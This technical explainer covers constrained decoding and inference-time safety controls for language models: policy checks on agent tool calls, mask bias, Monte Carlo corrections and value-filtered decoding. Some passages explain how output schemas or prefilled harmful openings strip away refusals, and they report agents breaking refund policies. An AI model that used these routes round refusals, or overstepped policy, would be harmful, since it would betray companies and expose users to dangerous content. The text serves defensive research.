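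4. If it can, the call runs. If it can't, the system discards the tokens back to the function name and the model tries again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. After a fixed number of attempts, the model receives an error message instead.

The solver checks whole calls rather than single tokens, so Agent-C is closer to a monitor on actions than to a mask. As with GRID's column check, Agent-C can safely discard a call because it hasn't run yet. A liveness rule such as "after opening a file, close it" is harder to enforce. If the model stops with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and its guarantee covers only sessions that end normally.

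Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, each with a written policy. The table gives percentages for the shop tasks. "Success" means the agent completed the task without breaking the policy.

| Model | Followed the policy, alone | With Agent-C | Success, alone | With Agent-C |
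|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |

Agents with Agent-C also followed the policy in every airline task. Part of the rise in success comes from how success is defined, because an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. But agents with Agent-C still had to complete their tasks to succeed, so the restrictions evidently allowed them to do so within the rules.

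Kamath and colleagues added 34 scenarios in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29 percent of the time in the shop scenarios, even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, no model carried out the harmful request in any scenario. Agent-C moderately increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task, from 333 seconds to 480.

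For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the system had no access to token probabilities, so it rejected whole calls and prompted the model again. On Qwen3-8B, the agent followed the policy in every task with either this method or token-level backtracking, but with backtracking it succeeded in 42 percent of the shop tasks rather than 37 percent and wrote about 40 percent fewer tokens. Checking each call before it runs guarantees that the agent follows the policy, and this works with any model.

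The 100 percent figure follows from the proof, since no call runs unless it passes the check. The guarantee covers the formal rule as applied to the symbols the checker receives, and either the rule or the symbols can differ from what the company intends. For example, the shop's policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the paper's formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". Someone else's gift card would therefore pass unless another check blocks it.

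The formal version of rule 3 above has a similar gap, because one approval would cover two refunds for the same order. The company could give each approval its own number and have the rule check that no earlier refund has used that number.

The record can also be wrong. Some policies in the tests require the customer's explicit consent, and for these Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records that the customer has agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so the checker can confirm that the call took place but not that the customer agreed. For rule 3, Agent-C can instead read the manager's entry in the company's system, through functions that the tool's developers provide.

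Even then, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. If a manager withdraws an approval just after the check, Agent-C will still let the refund go out unless the refund service checks the approval again when it pays.

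## What a mask does to the probabilities of whole outputs

A mask that is both sound and complete can still change a model's output in ways the developer didn't intend. Soundness and completeness concern which outputs are possible, but a mask also changes how likely each one is. Because it rescales the probabilities at every step, the permitted outputs usually don't keep the relative probabilities they had without the mask.

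### Masking and conditioning

We can find those preferences by letting the model write complete outputs without any control and discarding the forbidden ones. The remaining outputs follow the conditional distribution, in which each permitted output has its original probability divided by Z, the total probability of all permitted outputs. If one permitted output was three times as likely as another, it still is. This procedure, called rejection sampling, takes 1/Z attempts on average to get one permitted output, so it works well when Z is one half but is impractical when Z is one in ten million.

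Masking is much faster, but it produces a different distribution. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, show this with a model that writes three bits, each of them 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The rule is that the output must contain exactly one 1. Three outputs qualify, 001, 010 and 100, and since the model is equally likely to write each of them, each has a conditional probability of 1/3. A mask goes through the bits in order:

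1. Both values are allowed for the first bit, because each can still lead to a permitted output. Each has probability 1/2.
2. If the first bit is 1, the mask forces the other two to be 0. The output 100 therefore has probability 1/2.
3. If the first bit is 0, the second can be either value, and the mask then forces the third. The outputs 001 and 010 therefore have probability 1/4 each.

The mask permits exactly the right outputs, yet 100 comes out twice as often as either of the others. This is because the mask leaves 0 and 1 equally likely as the first bit, although two permitted outputs start with 0 and only one starts with 1.

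At each step, the mask divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, so an output's final probability is its original probability divided by the product of these totals. For 100 the totals are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives 1/8 ÷ 1/4 = 1/2. For 001 they are 1, 1 and 1/2, which gives 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4. Conditioning would divide every output's probability by the same number, 3/8. Masking therefore favours the outputs where it removed the most probability along the way.

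### The correct next-token rule

A next-token control can produce the conditional distribution exactly if it also has the completion probability at each step. The completion probability C(x) is the probability that the unmodified model, continuing from prefix x, ends in a permitted output. In the three-bit example, C(0) = 1/2 and C(1) = 1/4.

To derive the rule, take a prefix x and a possible next token t. The probability that the model picks t and then goes on to finish a permitted output is P(t | x) × C(xt). Added up over all tokens, these probabilities give C(x). Among the continuations that end well, the share that begins with t is therefore:

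corrected P(t | x) = P(t | x) × C(xt) ÷ C(x)

The control multiplies each token's probability by its completion probability and rescales. For the first bit, this gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for 0 and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. After a 0, both values of the second bit have the same completion probability, so they split the 2/3 evenly and every output has probability 1/3.

The rule works for outputs of any length because the completion probabilities cancel. If we multiply the corrected probabilities along an output y, the C in the numerator of each step cancels the C in the denominator of the next, which leaves P(y) × C(y) ÷ C(empty prefix). C(y) is 1 for a finished permitted output and C(empty prefix) is Z, so the result is P(y) ÷ Z.

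*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to prove that an ordinary mask gives the correct probabilities at a step if and only if the completion probability is the same for every allowed token. In the proof, let A(x) be the total probability of the allowed tokens, so that the mask gives each allowed token t probability P(t | x) ÷ A(x).

- If this equals the corrected probability for every allowed token, then C(xt) = C(x) ÷ A(x), which doesn't depend on t.
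- If every allowed token has the same completion probability c, then C(x) = c × A(x). The corrected probability is P(t | x) × c ÷ (c × A(x)), and the c cancels.

The completion probabilities only have to be equal, not high. They are trivially equal when a rule fixes only the opening words of an answer. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) gives this as an easy case, because the system can start from the required words and let the model continue normally.

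With the ban on "Bluefin", the chance of avoiding the name can differ greatly between openings. Suppose a customer asks for the project's code name. Without the mask, the model begins "The project's name is" with probability 0.9 and then avoids the name only 1 percent of the time. With probability 0.1 it declines to answer and never gives the name. The mask allows both openings, so 90 percent of answers still start the revealing sentence and usually have to continue some other way after "Blue". Under the corrected rule, the openings have weights 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the assistant declines about 92 percent of the time.

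### How large the difference can be

Nie and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each output. For the three-bit example, this is half of 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12, or 1/6. The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common.

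The largest gap Nie and colleagues report for an actual language model is on a balanced-brackets task. The task permits 988 outputs, each with at most 16 brackets nested at most three deep. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the distance between the masked and conditioned distributions was 0.996, so they barely overlapped. Without the mask, the model writes a permitted output about once in ten million attempts.

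This doesn't mean that the masked outputs were bad. In a follow-up run on the same task, the conditional distribution put almost all its probability on the empty output, which counts as balanced, so an exact method would have returned nothing nearly every time. The conditional distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities for the permitted outputs, so it is useful only if those probabilities favor good outputs. Nie and colleagues say that the follow-up result is not a benchmark for production use.

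The JSON results are closer to ordinary use. For small schemas with between 3 and 24 permitted objects, the distance with the same model ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose the company's assistant has to label each message as "refund" or "other", and the vocabulary splits "refund" into "re" and "fund". For one message, the model without a mask would write "return" with probability 0.6, "other" with 0.3 and "refund" with 0.1. The mask allows "re", which has probability 0.7 because "return" also starts with it, and then allows only "fund". The assistant therefore labels the message "refund" 70 percent of the time, although the model without the mask is three times as likely to write "other". Under the corrected rule, the figure would be 25 percent.

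These errors matter most when someone uses the frequencies, for example by sampling ten labels and treating the share that are "refund" as a measure of confidence. A company that only needs a valid label may never notice them. Choosing labels that start with different tokens can reduce the errors.

Limits on a total produce a similar distortion. Nie and colleagues calculated the effect for a toy model that writes 30 bits, each a 1 with probability 0.7, under a rule that allows at most 15 ones. The mask lets the model write ones at its usual rate until it has used all 15, then allows only zeros. Under the correct distribution, the first bit would be a 1 only 48 percent of the time, rather than 70. The distance between the masked and correct distributions was 0.91, even though a simple counter is enough to enforce the rule.

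Nie and colleagues were mainly interested in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The technique is lossless in that it reproduces whatever distribution it is given, so with a mask in place it reproduces the masked distribution. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the outputs stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

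### Why nobody can compute the correction exactly in general

Calculating every completion probability for the 30-bit model took less than a millisecond. The bits are independent, so the calculation only has to track the position and the number of ones so far. The same approach works for any model that summarises the past in a small number of states, combined with any rule that a finite automaton can check. A large language model has no such summary, because its next token can depend on anything in the prefix.

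Pachet and Roy prove that this makes the exact calculation intractable in general, even for a very simple rule, namely that the output must have a given length. Their proof starts from a logical formula with m variables, each true or false, and builds a model from it:

1. The model writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The bits assign a value to every variable.
2. If these values make the formula true, the model ends the output at once.
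3. If they don't, it writes one more token and then ends the output.

The rule now is that the output must be exactly m + 1 tokens long, counting the end-of-sequence token. An output meets this rule exactly when its bits make the formula true. The total probability Z of the permitted outputs is therefore the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, divided by 2ᵐ. For the formula "a or b", three of the four assignments satisfy it, so Z is 3/4. Anyone who could compute Z for every model of this kind could also count the satisfying assignments of every formula.

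That counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the mask for the same rule is simple, because it only has to block the end-of-sequence token until the right position and then force it.

The difficulty in this proof comes from the model, but it can also come from the grammar. Nie and colleagues prove that computing completion probabilities for context-free grammars is #P-hard even if the model ignores the prefix.

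Both results are about computing exact values in the worst case. Real language models don't have logical formulas built into them, and a control can estimate the completion probability by letting the model continue from each candidate token a few times and counting how often the output is valid. Nie and colleagues tried this on the bracket task with a toy model. Eight trial continuations per candidate reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but required about 86 extra model runs per output token.

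### Approximate corrections and their costs

Sequential Monte Carlo is a cheaper method that works on several partial outputs, or particles, at once. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps until every particle is finished:

1. Extend each particle by one token, drawn under the mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed at that step.
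3. Draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. Particles with low weights tend to disappear, and those with high weights tend to be there several times.

The weights undo the divisions that distort the masked distribution. In the three-bit example, about half the particles begin with 1. At the second bit, the mask removes half the probability for these particles and none for the others. This halves their weights, so their share of the total weight falls from 1/2 to the correct 1/3. The result approaches the conditional distribution as the number of particles grows, but the number needed can rise exponentially with the gap between the masked and conditional distributions.

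Loula and colleagues used ten particles in their main tests. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote SQL queries, its accuracy was 53.1 percent without control, 55.9 percent with a grammar mask, and 59.7 percent with both the mask and the weights. They describe the gains from adding the weights as modest compared with those from other parts of their system, such as running partial programs to look for errors.

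The second step requires the total probability of all allowed tokens, so the system has to check the whole vocabulary. Grammar engines do this quickly, but a rule that exists only as a program may take far too long to run on 100,000 tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids most of these checks. It draws a token from the unmasked distribution and checks only that one. If the rule forbids the token, the method removes it and draws again. It usually accepts a token after two or three checks, and the accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under a full mask. In a test of matching text patterns, this took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for a full mask.

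This makes masking faster but doesn't correct it. For the weights, the method has to estimate the total probability of the allowed tokens without having checked them all. It keeps drawing until it finds a second allowed token, which may be the same as the first, and calculates:

estimate = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) ÷ (1 + number of tokens rejected in total)

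This estimate is right on average, which is all that sequential Monte Carlo needs. Suppose there are only two tokens, one allowed and one forbidden, with probability 0.5 each. The formula gives 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0.25 half of the time. The average is 0.5, the allowed token's probability.

Lipkin and colleagues tested the combination with five particles. Scores are out of 100, and times are in seconds per task:

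| Task | Score, no control | Score, masked | Score, corrected | Time, masked | Time, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| JSON | 68.3 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 | 18.0 | 52.8 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Text patterns | 57.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The correction made no difference in the last two tasks. Lipkin and colleagues point out that these are the tasks in which the check on each token is exact, so the model never enters a dead end. The JSON check, by contrast, detects some violations only when the document is finished. Much of the benefit in the first three tasks may therefore come from dropping stuck particles rather than from restoring the model's relative probabilities. A developer who already has an exact mask should probably expect less benefit from these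 methods than the JSON task showed.

Dang and colleagues improve the mask from which the particles are drawn. Their simpler version counts the remaining tokens, much like Kato and Tarashima's length-aware JSON mask, and makes generation only about 10 percent slower than with no control. The second version also estimates completion probabilities. Because the language model is too complex for the exact calculation, they train a hidden Markov model, an older type of sequence model, to imitate it. The hidden Markov model has a fixed number of internal states, so the calculation that worked for the 30-bit model works here too. Training takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and generation is 3 to 10 times slower.

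In an SQL-writing test with eight particles, an ordinary mask reached 67.2 percent accuracy, the mask that counted tokens reached 69.0 percent, and the version with the imitation model reached 69.1 percent. With a single particle, the imitation model lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 56.2 percent. Counting tokens seems to be the better trade-off for this task. In a function-calling test with 16 particles, the ordinary mask left 4.6 percent of JSON outputs invalid, and both new versions left none.

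*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIM, the correction that needs the least computation so far. SHIM uses the parser and lexer states that a grammar engine already computes. The developer has the model write 1,000 outputs without control and records, for every token, the two states and whether the finished output was grammatical. A small statistical model learns to predict the completion probability from these records, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each allowed token. It never restores a masked token, so the guarantee of grammatical output still holds.

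On 14 small grammars for logic problems, SHIM's distribution was on average four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than plain masking was, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It took between 2.5 and 3.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. The results for four SQL tasks were mixed, and for one of them every version of SHIM was further from the target than the mask alone. SHIM treats two prefixes alike if they leave the parser and lexer in the same states, even if the model would continue them very differently. It also needs new training for every grammar and every model. (Filters that drop tokens by predicted risk rely on a similar estimate, with safety in place of grammar.)

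### When the rule removes the refusal

All of these corrections aim for the conditional distribution, which is a poor target if the rule excludes the answer that the model should give. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the company then requires the answer to be a JSON object:

| Response | Probability without control | Probability with JSON required |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in plain language | 0.90 | 0 |
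| Harmful JSON object | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Harmless JSON object | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The rule doesn't concern harm, but applying it raises the share of harmful answers from 8 to 80 percent. Exact conditioning gives the same figure, 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80, so the increase isn't a masking error. If the model always completes the JSON objects it begins, every allowed token has the same completion probability and the mask is already exact. Sequential Monte Carlo and the other methods then have nothing to correct, and a perfect version of any of them would still return the harmful object four times out of five.

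The result depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the harmful and harmless objects. Suppose a model refuses in plain language 99.9 percent of the time, and produces the harmful object 0.08 percent of the time and the harmless one 0.02 percent. Under the mask, it also produces the harmful object 80 percent of the time. A low rate of harmful answers in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under a schema. Researchers have found that output constraints can weaken refusals in real models.

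A company can watch for this effect by having the software that applies the mask record how much probability it removes. If the prompt asks for JSON, a model will normally put almost all its probability on an opening bracket. When the mask removes 90 percent of the probability at the first token, the model was about to write something else, possibly a refusal. The software could then stop and send the request to another check.

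### How much depends on the first few tokens

Whether a model writes the harmful or the harmless object depends on how far its safety training reaches beyond the opening of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that it did not reach very far at the time. Models refused harmful requests in highly uniform language. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Google's Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

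They then tested how much these openings matter by starting the answers of models without safety training with a refusal phrase. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests when it wrote freely, but only 2 to 16 percent when its answers began with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma model, the figure fell from 85.4 percent to between 1 and 14 percent. A model can therefore appear safe even if training does little more than make these phrases likely.

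Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of trained and untrained models along the text of harmful answers. The probabilities differed mainly in the first few tokens. When given the first several tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models continued with harmful content more than half the time. A format rule that excludes plain language removes the tokens that the training affected most.

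Training can extend this effect. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, which made the model more robust against several kinds of attack. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that such training helps less as the harmful text gets longer. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma 2 model with the additional training refused to continue in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version almost never refused. The more recent models they tested had the same weakness. Several went from refusing nearly every request to refusing fewer than 10 percent after 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25 percent after 100 tokens.

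Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) seem to make further progress in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* by ordering the training examples from easy to hard for the model being trained. This lowered the rate of harmful answers by 13.6 percentage points on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They also report that the training affects more than the first few tokens. In the JSON example, training that affects later tokens would move probability from the harmful object to the harmless one, which is the only change to the model that helps once a plain-language refusal is impossible.

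Zhang and colleagues propose a check during generation instead. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system copies the text so far, adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the real answer; otherwise it discards the copy. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95 percent, even 500 tokens into a harmful answer. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the marker. It stopped nearly all harmful answers in open-weight models, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. If the answer has to follow a schema, the system would need to leave the copy unmasked, because otherwise the mask would block the refusal there too.

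### Keeping a refusal possible

The simplest remedy is to permit a refusal in every schema. Suppose the company's grammar accepts either a JSON object or the sentence "I can't help with that." The model words its refusals in many ways, so assume that this exact sentence accounts for 0.30 of the 0.90 probability of a refusal. Assume also that every refusal begins with "I", and that after "I" the mask forces the rest of the accepted sentence. The mask then keeps the full 0.90 for the refusal, and harmful objects stay at 8 percent.

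Exact conditioning does worse here because it counts only the 0.30 for the permitted sentence, which makes the harmful share 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 20 percent. The plain mask's bias happens to favour safety, because it transfers the probability of every refusal that starts the same way to the one the grammar permits. A company that corrects for the bias should therefore check how the correction affects refusals, rather than assume that a more faithful distribution is safer.

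If other software always needs JSON, the refusal must also be a JSON object. The company can add a first field that marks the output as an answer or a refusal, with different required fields for each. This field should come at the start, where safety training has the most influence. A true-or-false field at the end comes too late, because the model has already written the answer. The company should also explain in the prompt how to decline. If the model would almost never write the refusal object on its own, allowing it adds little probability, and the harmful share would stay close to 80 percent.

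Some providers handle refusals outside the schema. According to OpenAI's documentation, its schema mode reports a refusal in a separate field of the response, so that the developer's software can detect it. Anthropic's documentation warns that a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the output may not match it. In both cases, the developer's software has to expect a response that isn't the requested object. If the software repeats the request until it gets a valid object, it gives the model more chances to write a harmful one.

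The company also has to decide who may set the constraints. Anyone who can supply a grammar, a schema or a list of logit biases has more control over the answer than someone who can only write a prompt, and can rule out every refusal, on purpose or by accident. The company should therefore keep these settings in its own code and review changes to them as it would changes to its safety instructions. If customers need different output formats, it can let them choose from schemas it has already tested with harmful requests.

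## Filtering tokens by the predicted safety of the finished output

The company's fourth rule forbids answers that convey dangerous instructions, however they are worded. Whether an answer complies depends on a judge's verdict on the complete text, which comes too late for a next-token control to use. Some researchers therefore try to predict the verdict while the model is still writing. At each step, a classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be safe if the model chooses each candidate token, and the control favours the tokens with the highest estimates.

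### A safety score for each token

The value function V gives the probability that the judge will find the finished output safe if the unmodified model continues from a given prompt and prefix. It is like the completion probability, but with a judge's verdict in place of a formal rule. V at a prefix is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities for those tokens. When the output ends, V is 1 if the judge finds it safe and 0 otherwise.

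Suppose an assistant is explaining how to clean a fish tank and has written "Mix the bleach with". The table gives three possible next tokens, with invented values of V, and their probabilities under two kinds of control:

| Next token | Probability | V | Exponential, λ = 2 | Exponential, λ = 10 | Threshold, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.672 | 0.910 | 0.625 |
| soap | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.281 | 0.090 | 0.375 |
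| ammonia | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Exponential reweighting multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV) and rescales. A larger λ favors tokens with high V more strongly, but every token remains possible. A hard threshold masks the tokens whose V is below c and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. For example, the threshold keeps "water" and "soap" at 5 to 3. Exponential reweighting also shifts probability from "soap" to "water", even though both are probably fine.

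Both rules stay as close to the model's own distribution, in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as their conditions allow. The threshold rule requires every permitted token to have a V of at least c. If the control chooses a new λ at each step, exponential reweighting requires only that the average V be at least c. In the example, the average is already 0.75, so with c = 0.5 the control would set λ to zero and leave "ammonia" at 20 percent.

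Errors in the estimates also affect the two rules differently. Under the threshold rule, an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. If every estimate in the table were off by 0.1, the same tokens would pass. Einbinder and colleagues prove that under exponential reweighting, errors of up to η can shift the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of up to tanh(λη/2), which is 0.46 for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. The threshold rule loses this advantage when many tokens have values close to c.

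### What value-filtered decoding guarantees

Einbinder and colleagues' method, value-filtered decoding, applies the threshold rule at every step. Their theorems assume that the control uses the true V. A prefix's V is the average of the V values of its possible next tokens, so at least one of those tokens has a V at least as high as the prefix's. The model can therefore always continue from a prefix that has passed the filter. Removing low values from an average can only raise it, so the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt. From any prefix that passes the filter, the answer also ends safely with a probability of at least c.

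Another theorem limits how many safe answers the filter disturbs. Let p be the probability that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely. Among its safe answers to that prompt, the share in which V ever drops below c is at most:

c ÷ (1 − c) × (1 − p) ÷ p

For a mix of prompts, the bound uses the average of (1 − p) ÷ p over the safe answers. The proof tracks how suspicious the text looks as it grows:

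1. For each prefix, let L be its probability among the model's unsafe answers divided by its probability among the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, L = (1 − V) ÷ V × p ÷ (1 − p).
2. L starts at 1, and among safe answers its average remains 1 at every later step.
3. If a quantity is never negative and behaves in this way, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. This is Ville's inequality.
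4. V drops below c exactly when L rises above (1 − c) ÷ c × p ÷ (1 − p). For p = 0.95 and c = 0.1, this is 9 × 19 = 171, so it happens in at most 1 of 171 safe answers, or about 0.6 percent.

For prompts that the model answers safely 95 percent of the time, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| Threshold c | Safe answers disturbed, at most | Unsafe answers allowed by the floor |
|---|---|---|
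| 0.1 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 5% |

A floor of 0.5 is a weak guarantee, since half the answers could be unsafe, ten times as many as without the filter. Raising c to 0.95 brings the floor up to the model's safety rate without the filter, but makes the bound on disturbed answers useless. That bound is also useless at c = 0.5 for any prompt that the model answers unsafely at least half the time, and a company needs a filter most for those prompts.

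With the true V, however, the filter would be far safer than its floor. V is 0 for an unsafe answer that has just ended, so any threshold above zero would block that ending. As long as some first token passes, the model could always continue to a safe ending, and no unsafe answer would get through, even at c = 0.1. A real filter is less safe only because it has to estimate V.

### Learning the score and setting the threshold

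To estimate V, Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network on the language model's internal states. They used 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each, and another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled every answer safe or unsafe. On a balanced sample of 280 answers, the researchers agreed with its labels 91 percent of the time.

The network ranks answers well, but its probabilities are less reliable. On average, they differed from the observed frequencies by 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the dataset and the position in the answer. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network recognised 53 to 78 percent of the unsafe answers.

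The bound on disturbed answers no longer holds once an estimate replaces the true V. Einbinder and colleagues restore it by choosing c with a statistical method, conformal calibration:

1. The unfiltered model answers 1,000 prompts that played no part in the training, and the researchers keep only the safe answers.
2. For each safe answer, they record the lowest estimate at any point in the text. The filter would have interfered with that answer if this estimate was below c.
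3. They pick the highest c at which the filter would have interfered with no more than a chosen share of the answers.

With 860 safe answers and a limit of 5 percent, for instance, the filter may interfere with at most 42 of them. However bad the classifier is, the filter then has at most a 5 percent chance of interfering with a new safe answer, provided the answer comes from the same model and the same kind of prompts.

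The calibration uses only safe answers, so it can't measure or limit how many unsafe ones the filter misses. A classifier that gave every text the same score would satisfy the guarantee, since the filter would never interfere, but every harmful answer would get through.

The experiments measured how much the filter had to interfere to improve safety. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, 84 percent of answers were harmless without the filter.

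| Limit on needless interference | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 |

With a limit of 5 percent, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. With a limit of 45 percent, it removed more than half of the harmful answers but changed about 56 percent of all answers. Helpfulness fell slightly, but part of this decline is desirable because the judge counted every refusal as unhelpful, even when the request was harmful.

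Value-filtered decoding did better than exponential reweighting with the same estimates. At comparable settings, 93.5 percent of its answers were harmless on the HH-RLHF dataset, compared with 90.5 percent for reweighting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 93.5 and 79.5 percent. The other methods in the comparison changed every answer. When the researchers added random noise to the estimates, value-filtered decoding still did better in nearly every test.

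The harmlessness figures warrant some caution because the same judge supplied the training labels and the final verdicts. A network trained to predict this judge's verdicts will also learn its mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues also give examples of answers that were safe without the filter and unsafe with it. Blocking a token changes the text that follows, and if the safety estimates are wrong, the new answer can be less safe.

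The implementation can also select tokens below the safety threshold, so it isn't a strict mask. It draws up to 40 candidate tokens and takes the first whose safety estimate meets the threshold. If none does, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate. This fallback was rare at most settings, but its rate was about 70 percent at the most aggressive setting on HH-RLHF.

### A budget for unsafe content

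Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a much stronger guarantee, one that holds with probability one ("almost surely" in mathematical terms). They treat writing as a constrained decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action adds a token. A task cost measures how badly the finished answer does its job, and a separate cost model assigns each step a safety cost of zero or more. The goal is to minimize the task cost while keeping the total safety cost within a budget d.

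In the standard version of this problem, the budget applies to the average over all answers. If half the answers cost nothing and the other half cost twice the budget, the average is exactly on target, although half the answers have overspent. Ji and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. Ignoring a discount on later costs, it works like this:

1. The remaining budget starts at d.
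2. After each token, the system subtracts that token's safety cost. Costs are never negative, so the remaining budget can't recover.
3. Once the budget has run out, the task cost becomes infinite.

With a budget of 1 and token costs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the remaining budget falls to 0.7, then 0.2, then below zero, so the third token triggers the penalty. Any strategy with even a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding the budget, or a smaller one, has an infinite expected cost, so a strategy with a finite expected cost must stay within the budget with probability one.

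Such a strong guarantee is possible because whether an answer has exceeded its budget can be checked from the tokens generated so far. If the cost model can score every step and ending the answer adds no cost, an ordinary mask could give the same guarantee by blocking each token that would exceed the budget. The additional planning helps by steering the model towards good answers that fit within the budget, instead of letting it use up the budget mid-sentence.

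The guarantee covers only what the cost model scores as unsafe. If that model assigns no cost to dangerous instructions, perhaps because the wording is unusual, an answer containing them still counts as "almost surely safe." The guarantee also requires solving the decision problem, which is impractical for a large language model. The working system, InferenceGuard, instead uses a large finite penalty, a small network that predicts future costs, and a search over several possible continuations.

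The measured safety rates were 91.04 percent for Alpaca-7B and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already received safety training. Alpaca's rate shows how far a practical system can fall short of the theorem, even when a model rather than a person judges what is safe.

### How small errors accumulate

A learned score can be nearly right at every step and still lead to large errors over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, under a rule that forbids c. The control uses the scores as completion probabilities in the corrected next-token rule, so exact scores would make a and b equally common.

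Now suppose the score is 10 percent too high whenever the last letter is a. The control then picks a with probability 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 52.4 percent, instead of 50 percent. Over 100 letters, the total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19, but over 10,000 letters it is about 0.98, so the two distributions hardly overlap. The model still never writes c, because any text containing c scores zero. The error here affects only which permitted texts the model writes, but a safety score that is slightly too high for some kind of risky text could make that kind of text more common in the same way.

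In a second example, the score is correct but arrives one token late, so all candidates for the next token receive the same score and the control has no effect. The late score still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, but this is useful only if the system can go back and replace that token.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can do this. (It is therefore no longer a pure next-token control.) At each point it either adds a token or deletes the last one, choosing at random with these weights:

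- Adding a particular token has a weight equal to the token's probability times the score of the longer text.
- Deleting the last token has a weight equal to the score of the current text.

If the scores are exact, the algorithm is equally likely to add a token or delete one, because a text's score is the average of its continuations' scores. If the current text has a score of 0.8 but its continuations average only 0.2, the 0.8 was probably too high, and the algorithm deletes a token 80 percent of the time.

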